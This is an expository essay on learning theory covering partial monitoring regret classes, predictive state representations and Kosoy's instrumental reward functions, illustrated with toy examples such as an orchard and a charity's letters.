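The difference is greatest when the letters carry no information. The effective reward of a gift to the charity is then 0.5 every year, whether or not the nets arrive. The informed Alice and the ordinary Alice both give to the charity and score 0.5, so regret is zero every year, compared with 0.2 a year under the true reward. In Kosoy's three-state example, the effective reward is always 1/2, and using it instead of the true reward reduces the Bayesian regret from γ/2 to 0.

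An agent can therefore use the effective reward to choose its actions, but a regret bound proved for that reward does not control the regret it was meant to limit. Kosoy also objects on practical grounds that the effective reward is a complicated function of the whole history, so a general-purpose learning algorithm that ignores how that reward was derived might need far more computation.

### Partial monitoring

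The theory of *partial monitoring*, which Kosoy cites as closely related work, is the most complete account of how much feedback an agent needs for low regret to be possible. It leaves out states, so an action affects only the current round.

A partial monitoring game has a *loss function* L(a, x), which gives the loss from action a when the outcome is x, and a *signal function* Φ(a, x), which gives what the learner observes. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) describe a game in which an adversary secretly fixes a sequence of n outcomes. In each round, the learner chooses an action, suffers the loss without seeing it, and receives the signal. The learner knows both functions from the start but never sees the outcomes.

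Regret here is the learner's expected total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. The *minimax regret* is the smallest regret that any policy can guarantee against every sequence.

An orchard must sell or bin each of n apples without looking inside, and it never learns which were rotten. It loses 1 for each rotten apple it sells or healthy apple it bins, and nothing otherwise. Let m be the expected number of apples it sells. The orchard receives the same signals whether all the apples are rotten or all are healthy, so m is the same in both cases. Its expected loss is m if all are rotten and n − m if all are healthy. Binning everything would have avoided the first loss and selling everything would have avoided the second, so these losses are also its regrets. They add up to n, so at least one of them is n/2 or more. Tossing a fair coin for each apple gives an expected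 regret of exactly n/2 in both cases.

This is Kosoy's example without the states. The result does not depend on having an adversary, since Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that, for any game with finitely many actions, minimax regret equals the Bayesian regret of the best policy under the worst prior. In the orchard, the worst prior gives "all rotten" and "all healthy" a probability of one half each.

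### What a test is worth

Now suppose workers at the orchard taste apples instead of binning them. A tasted apple can't be sold, so the losses stay the same, but the workers learn whether the apple was rotten. This game is called apple tasting, and *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) shows that its minimax regret grows only as √n, up to logarithmic factors.

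A rough calculation shows why regret grows as √n over n apples. Suppose that each apple is rotten with probability 1/2 + g or 1/2 − g, and the learner doesn't know which. The wrong action then adds 2g to the expected regret per apple. The learner needs to taste around 1/g² apples to tell the two cases apart, and each tasting adds at most 2g, so the regret from learning is around 1/g. The regret from never learning is around gn. The learner can choose whichever course has less regret, so the adversary does the most damage by making the two equal. This happens when g is around 1/√n, which gives a regret of around √n.

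Suppose instead that the orchard can sell an apple, bin it unseen, or send it to a laboratory, which always costs 1 and reveals whether it was rotten. When rotten and healthy apples are about equally common, a guess costs 1/2 on average, so a test costs about 1/2 more, however small g is. The 1/g² tests now cost around 1/g² in total, which equals gn when g is n^(−1/3), so the regret is around n^(2/3).

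How fast regret grows depends on the loss from testing. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) describes the same game with emails in place of apples, where a spam filter can test an email by answering "don't know", for a loss of c. If c is more than 1/2, minimax regret grows as n^(2/3). If c is above 0 but no more than 1/2, it grows as √n, because testing is then at least as good as guessing when the two outcomes are equally common. Testing is worse than guessing only when one outcome is clearly more common, and a few tests are enough to detect that. If c is 0, the filter can answer "don't know" every time and have no regret.

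### The exact conditions

In every game with finitely many actions and outcomes, the minimax regret is zero or grows as √n, n^(2/3) or n. Antos and colleagues proved this for nearly all games with two outcomes, Bartók and colleagues extended the result to most finite games in 2014, and Lattimore and Szepesvári completed it in 2018. Their 2019 paper removed a remaining logarithmic factor from the √n class.

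To state the conditions, let d be the number of possible outcomes. The *cell* of an action is the set of outcome distributions for which it has the lowest expected loss. An action is *Pareto optimal* if its cell has the full dimension, d − 1. Two Pareto-optimal actions are *neighbours* if their cells share a boundary of dimension d − 2. In the orchard, an outcome distribution is the share of rotten apples, a number from 0 to 1. Selling is best from 0 to 1/2 and binning is best from 1/2 to 1. The two cells meet at 1/2, so the actions are neighbours.

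A game is *globally observable* if, for every pair of neighbours a and b, there is a function v of actions and signals such that

Σ v(c, Φ(c, x)) = L(a, x) − L(b, x) for every outcome x, summed over all actions c

It is *locally observable* if v can also be zero for every action except a, b and any others that are optimal everywhere on their shared boundary. The learner can then compare two neighbouring actions using only actions that incur no regret when the two are tied for best.

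| Class | Condition | Minimax regret | Rate at n = 1,000,000 | Orchard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | No neighbouring actions | 0 | 0 | Free test |
| Easy | Neighbours, locally observable | √n | 1,000 | Tasting, or a test costing up to 1/2 |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | n^(2/3) | 10,000 | Test costing more than 1/2 |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | n | 1,000,000 | No test |

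In the orchard, the loss from selling minus the loss from the alternative is 1 for a rotten apple and −1 for a healthy one. With tasting, we can set v to 1 for tasting a rotten apple, −1 for tasting a healthy one, and 0 for selling. The same values work for the laboratory test. But if the test costs more than 1/2, it is never optimal, so the game is only globally observable. Without any test, the sum on the left is the same for every apple, so it can't equal both 1 and −1.

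After a million apples, the average regret per apple is around 0.001 in the easy games, 0.01 in the hard ones and 0.5 in the hopeless game, the orchard without a test. Halving the average takes four times as many apples in an easy game and eight times as many in a hard one, but in the hopeless game more apples don't reduce it.

These figures leave out constants, which can be large. For easy games without redundant actions, the explicit bound in Lattimore and Szepesvári's 2019 paper is k^(3/2)(d + 1)√(8n ln k), where k is the number of actions. For apple tasting over a million rounds, this comes to about 20,000 instead of 1,000. The four classes also require finitely many outcomes. *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore, 2022) shows that with infinitely many outcomes, regret can grow as any power of n between 1/2 and 1, up to smaller factors.

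### Learning from differences in loss

The signals need only determine how the losses of neighbouring actions differ, so none of these conditions requires the learner to see its own loss. If the orchard tastes one apple in ten at random, it can record +10 for each rotten apple it tastes, −10 for each healthy one, and 0 for each apple it sells. The expected entry for a rotten apple is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is the true difference in loss, and for a healthy apple it is −1. The average of the entries is therefore an unbiased estimate of how much worse selling has been than tasting. In general, the learner divides v by the probability of the action it took.

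In a game called cops and robbers, the learner sees the loss of every action except the one it chose. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove a smaller regret bound for this game than for the standard bandit problem, in which the learner sees only the loss of its chosen action. With k actions and n rounds, regret is at most √(2n ln k) in cops and robbers and at most √(2kn) in the bandit problem. For ten actions and a million rounds, the bounds are about 2,100 and 4,500. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) describes another case, in which the learner picks two options at once and collects both rewards, but observes only a noisy measurement of the difference between them.

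A learner can have low regret even if it cannot estimate its total loss. Suppose that on some days a thief steals money from the orchard undetected. If the amount stolen doesn't depend on what the orchard does with its apples, the theft adds the same amount to every action's loss and leaves regret unchanged. Similarly, Alice could care about the Flying Spaghetti Monster without increasing her regret, as long as nothing she does affects it.

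Alice's letters satisfy a version of the observability condition too. Lugosi, Mannor and Stoltz, in *Strategies for prediction under imperfect monitoring*, allow signals to be random, and the condition then applies to the expected value of v. Giving to the charity beats giving to the hospital by 0.6 if the nets arrive, and falls short by 0.4 if they do not. So Alice needs a score for photographs and a score for plain letters that satisfy

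0.9 · v(photographs) + 0.1 · v(plain) = 0.6

0.3 · v(photographs) + 0.7 · v(plain) = −0.4

The solution is a score of about 0.77 for a letter with photographs and −0.9 for a plain letter. If Alice averages these scores over many letters, she gets an unbiased estimate of the charity's advantage over the hospital, even though she never sees a net. Her choice has the same structure as apple tasting, but her test is less reliable.

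The scores are valid only because Alice knows how often photographs come under each hypothesis. If she also allows for staged photographs that come as often as photographs of real deliveries, the left side of the first equation would have to equal both 0.6 and −0.4. No scores satisfy both, so the game becomes hopeless. If she gives to the charity a share p of the time, her average regret is 0.6(1 − p) if the nets are delivered and 0.4p if the photographs are staged. Her worst-case regret is smallest at p = 0.6, where it is 0.24 a year.

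A learner may also need no feedback if it knows the loss function. Kirschner and colleagues describe a game in which the first action always earns 1, the second always earns 0, and the signal is always the same. The learner observes nothing useful but has no regret, because it already knows that the first action is better. If it did not know which action was better, its regret would grow in proportion to n.

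Even when the signals are good enough, a standard algorithm may fail to use them. Posterior sampling only takes actions that are best under some hypothesis. If a laboratory test costs 1, testing is never the best action, however many apples are rotten, so the algorithm never tests. Its regret then grows in proportion to n, although regret of order n^(2/3) is possible in this game. Kirschner and colleagues note that optimism, which means acting on the most favourable hypothesis that is still plausible, also fails in some games.

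They recommend *information-directed sampling* instead. In each round, the learner chooses the mixture of actions that minimises the ratio of its squared estimated regret to the information it expects to gain. Guessing about an apple yields no information, so while the learner is still unsure, a mixture with no tests has an infinite ratio. The algorithm therefore tests some apples, even though testing adds to its regret. Kirschner and colleagues prove that it achieves close to the best possible rate in every game with finitely many actions.

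### Changing the benchmark

A game counts as hopeless only because the learner is compared with the best action in hindsight, which may depend on facts that no signal reveals. In 1999, Aldo Rustichini proposed comparing the learner instead with an agent that knows only how often each signal occurs under each action.

Call two distributions of outcomes x and y equivalent if they give the same probabilities of signals for every action. This is prediction-equivalence, applied to a single round. Let π be a mixture of actions, and define

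V(π, x) = the largest value of L(π, y) over all y equivalent to x

V\*(x) = the smallest value of V(π, x) over all mixtures π

V\*(x) is the lowest expected loss that an agent could guarantee if it knew everything the signals can reveal about x. Lugosi and colleagues defend it as the best that a learner can reasonably hope for. Even a learner that knew the exact distribution of signals in advance would have to allow for every distribution of outcomes consistent with it.

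In the orchard without a test, all distributions are equivalent. If the orchard sells each apple with probability p, its worst-case loss is the larger of p and 1 − p, which is smallest when p is 1/2. The benchmark is therefore 1/2 per apple, and the orchard meets it by tossing a coin. Its regret falls from n/2 to 0. The same is true of Kosoy's three-state example, because an agent that picks its action at random gets an expected reward of 1/2 under either hypothesis.

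The benchmark rises when the signals carry some information. Lugosi and colleagues give an example with three outcomes and two actions. The risky action earns 1 in the first outcome and 0 in the others, while the safe action always earns 1/2. The learner sees the signal "a" after the first outcome and "b" after the third. After the second, it usually sees "a" but sees "b" with a small probability, say 0.2. If "a" appears 95% of the time, the first outcome must occur at least 75% of the time, because the second alone would produce "a" only 80% of the time. The risky action therefore guarantees an average of 0.75. If "a" appears 90% of the time or less, the risky action guarantees no more than 1/2, so the benchmark is the 1/2 from the safe action.

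Rustichini proved that in any finite game, a learner can bring its average regret by this measure to zero or below in the long run, but his proof didn't provide a practical method. Lugosi and colleagues gave the first efficient methods, with total regret of about n^(4/5) in the general case. Joon Kwon and Vianney Perchet later lowered this to n^(2/3), which is the best possible in general.

The division into four classes also fails under the new measure. Lattimore constructs a finite game that is hopeless by the ordinary measure, but whose regret under the new one grows as n^(4/7), up to smaller factors, or about 2,700 at a million rounds. The game has two hidden quantities, u and v, and the learner can act optimally once it knows the sign of either. It begins with about n^(4/7) rounds of high-regret tests, which measure both quantities to within n^(−2/7). If neither sign is clear, it switches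 to tests that measure only u and add about |u| + |v| regret each. It can run n^(6/7) of these before their total regret exceeds about n^(4/7), and they measure u to within n^(−3/7). If the sign of u is still unclear, the learner guesses, and a wrong guess adds at most about n^(−3/7) regret in each remaining round. Each of the three stages therefore adds around n^(4/7) regret in total.

If the signals determine the difference in loss between every pair of actions, the two measures give the same rate. Changing the benchmark therefore helps mainly where the ordinary guarantee cannot be achieved, and there the new guarantee can be very weak. The orchard that tosses coins has no regret under the new benchmark, but it will keep selling half its rotten apples and throwing away half its healthy ones, however long it runs.

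The new benchmark also doesn't depend on the agent's prior. Suppose again that the charity's letters carry no information. In the worst case the nets never arrive, so Alice can guarantee herself 0.4 a year only by always giving to the hospital. She then has no regret by Rustichini's measure, even if the nets would have arrived every time. By this measure, always giving to the hospital would be her best policy even if she thought delivery was 99% likely. Lattimore also scores the learner's own choices by their worst case, so a gift to the charity has a regret of 0.4 whether or not the nets arrive. Lugosi and colleagues use the learner's actual reward, so a gift that succeeds has a regret of −0.6.

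Rustichini's benchmark and the effective reward both remove the informed agent's knowledge of what can't be observed. The effective reward then averages over the prior, whereas Rustichini's benchmark assumes the worst case. For Alice, with even odds and uninformative letters, the effective reward gives a benchmark of 0.5 and favours the charity, while Rustichini's benchmark is 0.4 and favours the hospital. She couldn't learn from any letter which benchmark to use, so the choice depends on how far she trusts her prior.

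Kosoy also considers requiring only that the agent be Bayes-optimal, without requiring learnability. This would allow unobservable rewards, but Kosoy finds it too weak, because it guarantees nothing in any particular environment, and too strong, because computing a Bayes-optimal policy is intractable. Kosoy's main proposal keeps the fully informed benchmark but restricts the reward to functions that some experiment can estimate.

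## Which rewards are determined by predictions

A POMDP gives a reward to each hidden state, but the agent can only test what those states predict. If the predictions determine the reward, an agent that learns to predict well also learns what its states are worth. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) gives a condition under which predictions determine the reward in models with finitely many states.

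### Replacing hidden states with predictions

The condition concerns *predictive state representations*, which *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman and Sutton, 2001) proposed as an alternative to POMDPs. An agent with a POMDP tracks the probability of each hidden state, while one with a predictive state representation tracks the probabilities of the results of a few experiments, so every number it stores refers to something it could observe.

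A *test* is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "give to the charity, receive photographs". Its probability is the chance that the agent will see those observations if it takes those actions. The *outcome vector* of a test lists its probability from each hidden state. Suppose the hidden state, which never changes, is whether the charity delivers its nets or leaves them in the warehouse. The outcome vector is (0.9, 0.3) for the photographs test and (0.1, 0.7) for the plain letter test. To find a test's probability after some history, we average its outcome vector over the agent's beliefs about the state. If Alice thinks the two states are equally likely, the photographs test has probability 0.6.

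Tests are linearly independent if none of their outcome vectors is a weighted sum of the others. The members of a largest possible set of independent tests are *core tests*. The *outcome matrix* U has a row for each hidden state and a column for each core test. For Alice, two tests are enough:

| Hidden state | Photographs | Plain letter |
|---|---|---|
| Nets delivered | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Nets in warehouse | 0.3 | 0.7 |

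The probabilities of the core tests determine those of every other test. For example, the chance that the next two letters both contain photographs is 0.81 if the charity delivers and 0.09 if it does not. In both states, this equals 0.93 times the chance that the next letter contains photographs minus 0.27 times the chance that it is plain, so the same weights work whatever Alice believes. If she thinks the two states are equally likely, the result is 0.93 × 0.6 − 0.27 × 0.4 = 0.45. If the first letter contains photographs, her probability that the next one will too becomes 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. She can keep updating her predictions this way without referring to the nets.

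The number of core tests is the *rank* of the representation. Littman and Sutton prove that the rank never needs to exceed the number of hidden states in the smallest POMDP for the same system, and it can be lower. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, show that these models cover more systems than POMDPs do. They cite a system that needs only three core tests, although no finite number of hidden states can reproduce it. The models cover more systems mainly because their weights can be negative, like the −0.27 above, while the corresponding numbers in a POMDP are probabilities and can't be.

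### The condition on rewards

Let R be the *reward matrix*, with a row for each hidden state and a column for each action. According to Baisero and Amato, an agent can calculate its expected reward as a weighted sum of core-test probabilities if and only if every column of R lies in the *column space* of U, meaning that it is a weighted sum of the columns of U.

To see why the condition is sufficient, let b be the agent's beliefs about the hidden state and r the reward column for some action, so the expected reward is b · r. If r = Uw for some list of weights w, the expected reward is (b · U) · w, where b · U is the list of core-test probabilities.

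For Alice's gift to the charity, r is (1, 0), so the weights x and y must satisfy

0.9x + 0.1y = 1

0.3x + 0.7y = 0

The solution is x ≈ 1.17 and y = −0.5. With even odds, the expected reward is 1.17 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 0.5, as required. If staged photographs are also possible, the condition fails, because the staged-photograph state has the same row in U as the delivered-nets state but a different reward.

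In Kosoy's three-state example, the agent always receives the same observation, so every test has probability 1. U is a single column of ones, and only a constant reward satisfies the condition. Baisero and Amato use a model of this type to prove that sometimes no function of the test probabilities, linear or not, gives the right expected reward.

The condition is also necessary if the weighted sum has to be right for every possible belief. Baisero and Amato require it to be right only for beliefs that the agent can reach, and they assume that the agent can reach every state. This assumption is slightly too weak. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin before the agent starts, and the result never affects anything the agent sees. The agent can reach both states, but its belief stays at one half. If the reward is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the constant 1/2 gives the right expected reward after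 every history, even though (1, 0) is not in the column space. The theorem needs the stronger assumption that the beliefs the agent can reach span the whole space of beliefs, as they do in the paper's main example.

### The load/unload corridor

In that example, an agent moves left or right along a corridor of five cells. It picks up a load at the left end and drops it at the right end, and earns 1 each time it does either. It can carry only one load at a time. The agent sees "loading" at the left end, "unloading" at the right end and "travel" in between, but it never sees whether it is carrying anything.

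The agent can be loaded or unloaded in each of the five cells, so there are ten hidden states. Carrying a load makes no difference to any future observation, so the two rows of U for each cell are identical and the rank is only five. A weighted sum of test probabilities can therefore depend on the cell but not on the load. The true reward depends on both. At the left end it is 1 if the agent arrives empty and 0 if it arrives loaded, and at the right end these values are reversed.

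When the condition fails, Baisero and Amato use least squares to find the closest reward that satisfies it. In the corridor, this averages the rewards for the loaded and unloaded states of each cell, so the agent gets 0.5 for being at either end, loaded or not. The error is hard to spot in the weights because they apply to tests such as "move right and see travel, then move left and see loading". It becomes obvious only when we translate the weights back into rewards for the hidden states.

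The approximation changes which policy is best. Under the true reward, the agent should go back and forth, earning 1 every four moves. Under the approximate reward, going back and forth earns only 0.5 every four moves, while staying at one end earns 0.5 on every move, so the best policy is to go to one end and stay there. That policy earns at most 1 in total under the true reward.

### How often the condition fails

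Baisero and Amato checked 63 problems, 60 of them from Anthony Cassandra's online collection of classic POMDPs. Eight did not meet the condition, including six from the collection. In each of the eight, the largest error in the approximate reward was at least half the size of the largest true reward.

They were able to solve six of the eight within a reasonable time, and ran each policy for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The average returns, measured by the true reward, were as follows:

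| Problem | Optimal policy | Policy for the approximate reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| heaven/hell | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| line4-2goals | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| load/unload | 4.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| paint | 3.3 | 0.0 | −4.2 |
| parr | 7.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| stand-tiger | 49.2 | 0.0 | −122.3 |

The approximation does no damage in line4-2goals, where random moves do as well as the optimal policy. In parr the loss is small. In the other four problems, the agent loses most or all of what it could have earned, and in the corridor it does worse than random moves would. These are textbook problems that researchers designed for other purposes, so eight in 63 is a poor guide to how often the condition would fail for an agent with goals like Alice's.

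Researchers who planned with predictive state representations had mostly avoided the issue. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon, 2009) describes a simulated robot that learned a model from its camera images, but the researchers specified the reward themselves, as a linear function of the predictive state. Others made the reward part of the observation, which gives the agent extra evidence about the hidden state and so changes the problem.

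Baisero and Amato instead add expected rewards to the representation. A test can now end with one further action, and the agent tracks the probability of the test multiplied by the expected reward of that action. They prove that this extended representation matches the rewards of any finite POMDP, and in their experiments it produced policies as good as the optimal ones. But the rewards have to come from a POMDP that already includes them or from training in which they were visible. An agent that has only seen observations could fit many such extensions equally well, with the same test probabilities but different rewards.

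### Instrumental states

Kosoy instead defines the reward on predictions from the start. An *instrumental state* is a complete account of what the agent would observe from now on under every policy. Kosoy builds it up one step at a time. There is only one instrumental state for zero steps, since there is nothing to predict. An instrumental state for n + 1 steps gives, for each action, the probability of each observation and, for each observation that can occur, the n-step instrumental state that follows. The full instrumental state extends this to infinitely many steps.

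Any two different instrumental states give different probabilities of observations under some course of action, so an agent could in principle tell them apart statistically. Every hidden state in a POMDP corresponds to exactly one instrumental state, and prediction-equivalent hidden states correspond to the same one. Delivered nets and staged photographs are the same instrumental state if Alice can only read letters, but different ones if she can also send a surveyor.

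An *instrumental reward function* is a continuous affine function of the instrumental state. A function R is *affine* if the value of any mixture is the average of the values of its parts:

R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = p · R(μ) + (1 − p) · R(ν)

For instrumental states μ and ν and a probability p, the mixture is the state whose predictions match those of a lottery that gives μ with probability p and ν otherwise.

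A screen that shows either heads or tails each minute illustrates why R has to be affine. In state 1 it shows heads forever, and in state 2 it shows tails forever. In state 3 it picks heads or tails with equal probability and shows that forever. Suppose state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 10. An agent that gives each of them a probability of one half has an expected reward of 5. An agent that knows it is in state 3 makes the same predictions, with an even chance of seeing heads forever or tails forever. If state 3 were worth 7, the reward would depend on whether the screen made a random choice or the agent was ignorant of a choice already made. No observation could reveal which, so state 3 must be worth 5.

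A fourth state, in which the screen makes a new random choice every minute, could be worth 3 or 8. It can show heads and then tails, which no mixture of the first two states can do.

The requirement has less obvious consequences when the agent has a choice of actions. Kosoy notes that with two actions and two observations, the one-step instrumental states form a square. Suppose an agent faces two closed boxes, each of which may contain a coin, and opening one destroys the other. Its predictions consist of two numbers: the probability p of finding a coin if it opens the first box, and the probability q if it opens the second. These are the two sides of the square. If someone fills both boxes or neither, with equal probability, then p and q are both 1/2. If someone puts a coin in just one box, chosen at random, they are again both 1/2. An affine reward must give these two situations the same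 value, so

R(both) + R(neither) = R(first only) + R(second only)

The agent can value a coin in the first box at 0.25 and a coin in the second at 0.75. It can't have an instrumental reward of 1 when the boxes match and 0 otherwise, because that would make the left side 2 and the right side 0. The agent can observe either box by itself, but no experiment can compare them.

*Continuity* rules out rewards that depend on the infinitely distant future. Two instrumental states are close if their predictions are similar for a large number of steps, and a continuous reward must give close states similar values. For example, a reward of 1 if a screen ever shows tails and 0 if it never does is not continuous. If the screen will show heads for a million minutes and then tails, the predictions for those million minutes are the same as if it will show heads forever, but the reward is 1 higher. The difference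 stays 1 however late the tails comes. If the reward is instead 1/2ᵏ when the first tails comes in minute k, the difference shrinks to zero as k grows, so the reward is allowed.

### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

Kosoy gives a second definition in terms of experiments and proves it equivalent to the first. A *terminable policy* is a policy that can stop instead of taking another action, and that stops sooner or later with probability one in every environment. When it stops, the agent calculates a score from what it has seen. Let r(h) be the score for history h. The experiment then defines a reward:

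R(μ) = the expected value of r(h) when the agent runs the experiment in state μ

By the theorem, every reward of this form with bounded scores is continuous and affine. Conversely, every continuous affine reward between 0 and 1 has this form for some terminable policy and some scores between −2 and 2. A reward is therefore instrumental exactly when some experiment is certain to end and gives an unbiased estimate of it.

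The first part is easier to prove. A mixture of two states gives a mixture of the two sets of possible histories, so the expected score is affine. To show continuity, Kosoy proves that the probability of a terminable policy running for more than n steps goes to zero uniformly across all environments. Predictions about the distant future can therefore change the expected score only slightly.

For the second part, Kosoy constructs an experiment for any given reward, in which the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to how much the reward can vary with the result. In the box example, the agent opens the first box with probability 0.25 and the second with probability 0.75, and scores 1 if it finds a coin. The expected score is 0.25p + 0.75q, which equals the reward, although the agent never sees inside both boxes.

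If the reward depends on infinitely many steps, Kosoy splits it into a rough estimate from the first few steps and a series of shrinking corrections from later ones. The agent then measures one of these at random. For the reward of 1/2ᵏ, it can pick minute k with probability 1/2ᵏ, watch until then, and score 1 if the first tails comes in exactly that minute. It watches for two minutes on average.

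An unbiased estimate can still be a poor one. The weights of 1.17 and −0.5 for Alice's letters are scores of this kind, and only their average over many letters is informative. An agent therefore has to repeat such experiments, and it has to be able to return to similar states. (These conditions, along with a limit on the expected length of an experiment, reappear in Kosoy's regret bound.)

The estimate applies to the state at the start of the experiment, which the experiment may destroy. Kosoy illustrates this with Clippy, an imaginary agent that wants to make paperclips. Clippy pulls levers on a box to shape the scrap metal inside. It hears sounds that hint at what is happening, but it has to open a shutter to see the metal. Opening it makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins whatever Clippy has made, so Clippy should keep the shutter closed most of the time. The paperclips still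 count while they are out of sight, because the reward depends on what Clippy would see if it opened the shutter.

### Rewards that depend on the past

Kosoy also defines *semi-instrumental* rewards, which depend on both the instrumental state and the agent's history. For any fixed history, the reward must still be a continuous affine function of the instrumental state. An experiment can therefore still estimate the reward, but which experiment to run and how to score it may depend on the history. If the agent forgets its history, it may never be able to estimate the reward again.

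The corridor reward is an example. It isn't instrumental, since a loaded agent and an unloaded one expect the same observations. But once the agent has visited either end, it can work out from memory whether it is carrying a load, because it has one only if the last end it visited was the left. An agent needs only one bit of memory to do the task perfectly. An agent with a predictive state representation fails because it keeps only what it needs for prediction, which doesn't include whether it is loaded.

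Baisero and Amato's condition therefore fails for two different reasons. Alice cannot distinguish real photographs from staged ones because she lacks evidence, and a better memory would not help her. The agent in the corridor receives all the evidence it needs but discards it.

Kosoy argues that instrumental rewards are the better model of goal-directed behaviour, because they depend only on the state of the environment. For any policy, there is a semi-instrumental reward that makes it Bayes-optimal, such as one that rewards the agent for having followed that policy so far. The perceived effective reward is semi-instrumental, since it depends only on the history, and we have seen that a regret bound for it guarantees little. But the corridor example is a reason not to exclude semi-instrumental rewards altogether. Carrying goods from one place to another is an ordinary goal, yet whether it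 is instrumental depends on whether the carrier can feel the weight of the goods.

### What the two conditions exclude

In a finite POMDP whose rewards depend only on the hidden state, a reward is instrumental if and only if it is a weighted sum of core-test probabilities. If the reward is such a sum, each probability in it is an affine function of the instrumental state and involves finitely many steps, so the reward is affine and continuous, and therefore instrumental. Conversely, if the reward is instrumental, then by Kosoy's theorem it is the expected score of some experiment, which is a weighted sum of the probabilities of the histories on which the experiment can end. Each of those histories is a test, so its outcome vector lies in the column space of U, and so does the weighted sum of these vectors.

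This also justifies Baisero and Amato's choice to consider only linear functions of the test probabilities, which they made for tractability. If no linear function gives the right expected reward for every belief, no nonlinear function does either.

Both conditions exclude any concern for the Flying Spaghetti Monster and any preference for matching boxes. Baisero and Amato's condition applies to one model at a time, and they can say how far a given reward is from satisfying it. Kosoy's reward functions apply to every model at once, because each hidden state in each model corresponds to an instrumental state that already has a value. They also apply to systems that no finite POMDP can describe.

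Instrumental rewards cannot express one goal that seems reasonable. Kosoy describes a robot bodyguard that can save someone's life only by blocking bullets with its body, which would destroy it. Suppose we represent the robot's death by a special observation that it receives forever afterwards. The predictions are then the same in every possible world after its death, so these worlds are one instrumental state with one fixed reward, whether or not the person survives. A semi-instrumental reward could depend on what the robot saw before it died, but not on whether the person survived.

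Kosoy considers allowing hypotheses in which the agent becomes a ghost when it dies, still able to see the world but not to affect it. Different outcomes would then be different instrumental states, but Kosoy thinks this approach is too fragile to rely on. The alternative is to let the reward vary freely between states in which the agent is dead, and to have the agent learn from an outside adviser when to sacrifice itself. Kosoy thinks a regret bound for this alternative is plausible but leaves the proof to future work.

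### Extending a reward beyond one model

People usually state a goal in terms of a particular model of the world. Alice might start with a model that has only two states, one where the charity delivers the nets, with a reward of 1, and one where the nets stay in the warehouse, with a reward of 0. To turn this into an instrumental reward function, she has to assign a value to every instrumental state, including those that don't correspond to anything in her model. Kosoy leaves open how to do this.

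Because the function must be affine, the values of Alice's two states fix the value of every mixture of them. The specified rewards can also be inconsistent. For example, no extension exists if the first three states of the screen are given rewards of 0, 10 and 7. In most cases, though, a great many extensions are possible.

Suppose that in Alice's model, a surveyor would find nets in the first state and none in the second. She could define her reward by the letters, with scores of 1.17 and −0.5, or by the surveyor's report, with scores of 1 and 0. The two definitions agree on both of her states and on every mixture of them. But for the charity that stages its photographs, which isn't in her model, the reward is 1.17 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1, or about 1, using the letters and 0 using the surveyor's report. An agent with the first reward function would be satisfied with staged photographs. Alice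 can't use Baisero and Amato's condition to choose between the definitions, because the letters and the surveyor's reports each provide a core set for her original model, and both reproduce its rewards exactly.

Kosoy suggests a few ways to choose an extension. One is to take the function that varies least over the whole space of instrumental states, but the natural measures of variation often produce ties, so this may not give a single function. Another is to use Peter de Blanc's method for translating a reward from one model to another, but Kosoy sees no reason why the result should be affine.

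The remaining suggestion is to prefer simpler extensions. The theorem on experiments lets us describe an instrumental reward by a program that runs the experiment and calculates the score, provided such a program exists. The agent could then adopt the extension with the shortest program, or average over all the extensions, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. For Alice, this would probably favour the surveyor, since "score 1 if there are nets" is simpler than a rule with two odd fractions. But if photographs in her original model always came when the nets arrived and never otherwise, "score 1 if there are photographs" would be just as simple and fit her two states just as well.

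## Learning when reward can be checked only sometimes

In Kosoy's example, Clippy ruins its paperclips whenever it opens the shutter to check on them. The box also contains mice, which may undo a good result. Clippy therefore has to learn from occasional glimpses which levers and sounds are associated with paperclips.

The robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight has an easier job, because the only thing it doesn't know is which metal is heavier. But it can't sort a ball while it is weighing one, so checking also takes time away from sorting.

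Both agents have to decide how often to check, because they get nothing done if they check constantly but may do the wrong thing forever if they never do. Kosoy's Theorem 2 gives a schedule of checks that brings average regret to zero, though only for agents that can see the state, as the robot can.

### Posterior sampling with scheduled checks

Ordinary posterior sampling may never run a costly check, as with the orchard's laboratory test, so Kosoy's algorithm adds the checks on a schedule. The agent repeats four steps:

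1. It draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior. The hypothesis gives the probability of every next state, and these probabilities also determine the reward of each state.
2. It works out the best policy under that hypothesis and follows it for a random number of steps. Every number from 1 to 2T − 1 is equally likely, so the average is T.
3. It stops work and runs the experiment that estimates the reward of its current state.
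4. It updates its posterior on everything it has observed, including the experiment, and starts again.

Suppose gold is heavier but the robot draws the hypothesis that silver is. It puts silver balls in the bin for heavy ones until the time runs out, then weighs a ball. The result makes the hypothesis less probable, so the robot is less likely to draw it again.

The working periods have random lengths so that the agent doesn't keep checking the same states and missing others. For example, suppose an agent goes round a loop of ten states, and each check ends in the state where it began. If the agent checked after exactly 100 steps each time, it would always check the same state and could remain wrong about the other nine. With random lengths, a check has at least a 1 in 2T chance of beginning at each working step.

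The agent doesn't have to calculate the experiment's score, because its posterior already reflects the same observations. Kosoy uses the score only in the proof, to bound how far the rewards under a sampled hypothesis can be from the true ones.

### The regret bound

As γ approaches 1, the Bayesian regret of this algorithm is at most

C · ∛[ (τ + t)(D₁ + 1)(D₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)) ]

Utility is again scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and C is the same constant for every problem. The experiment takes at most t steps in expectation, whatever the state and environment. τ is the most that the starting state can change the agent's total reward under any hypothesis, if the agent acts optimally.

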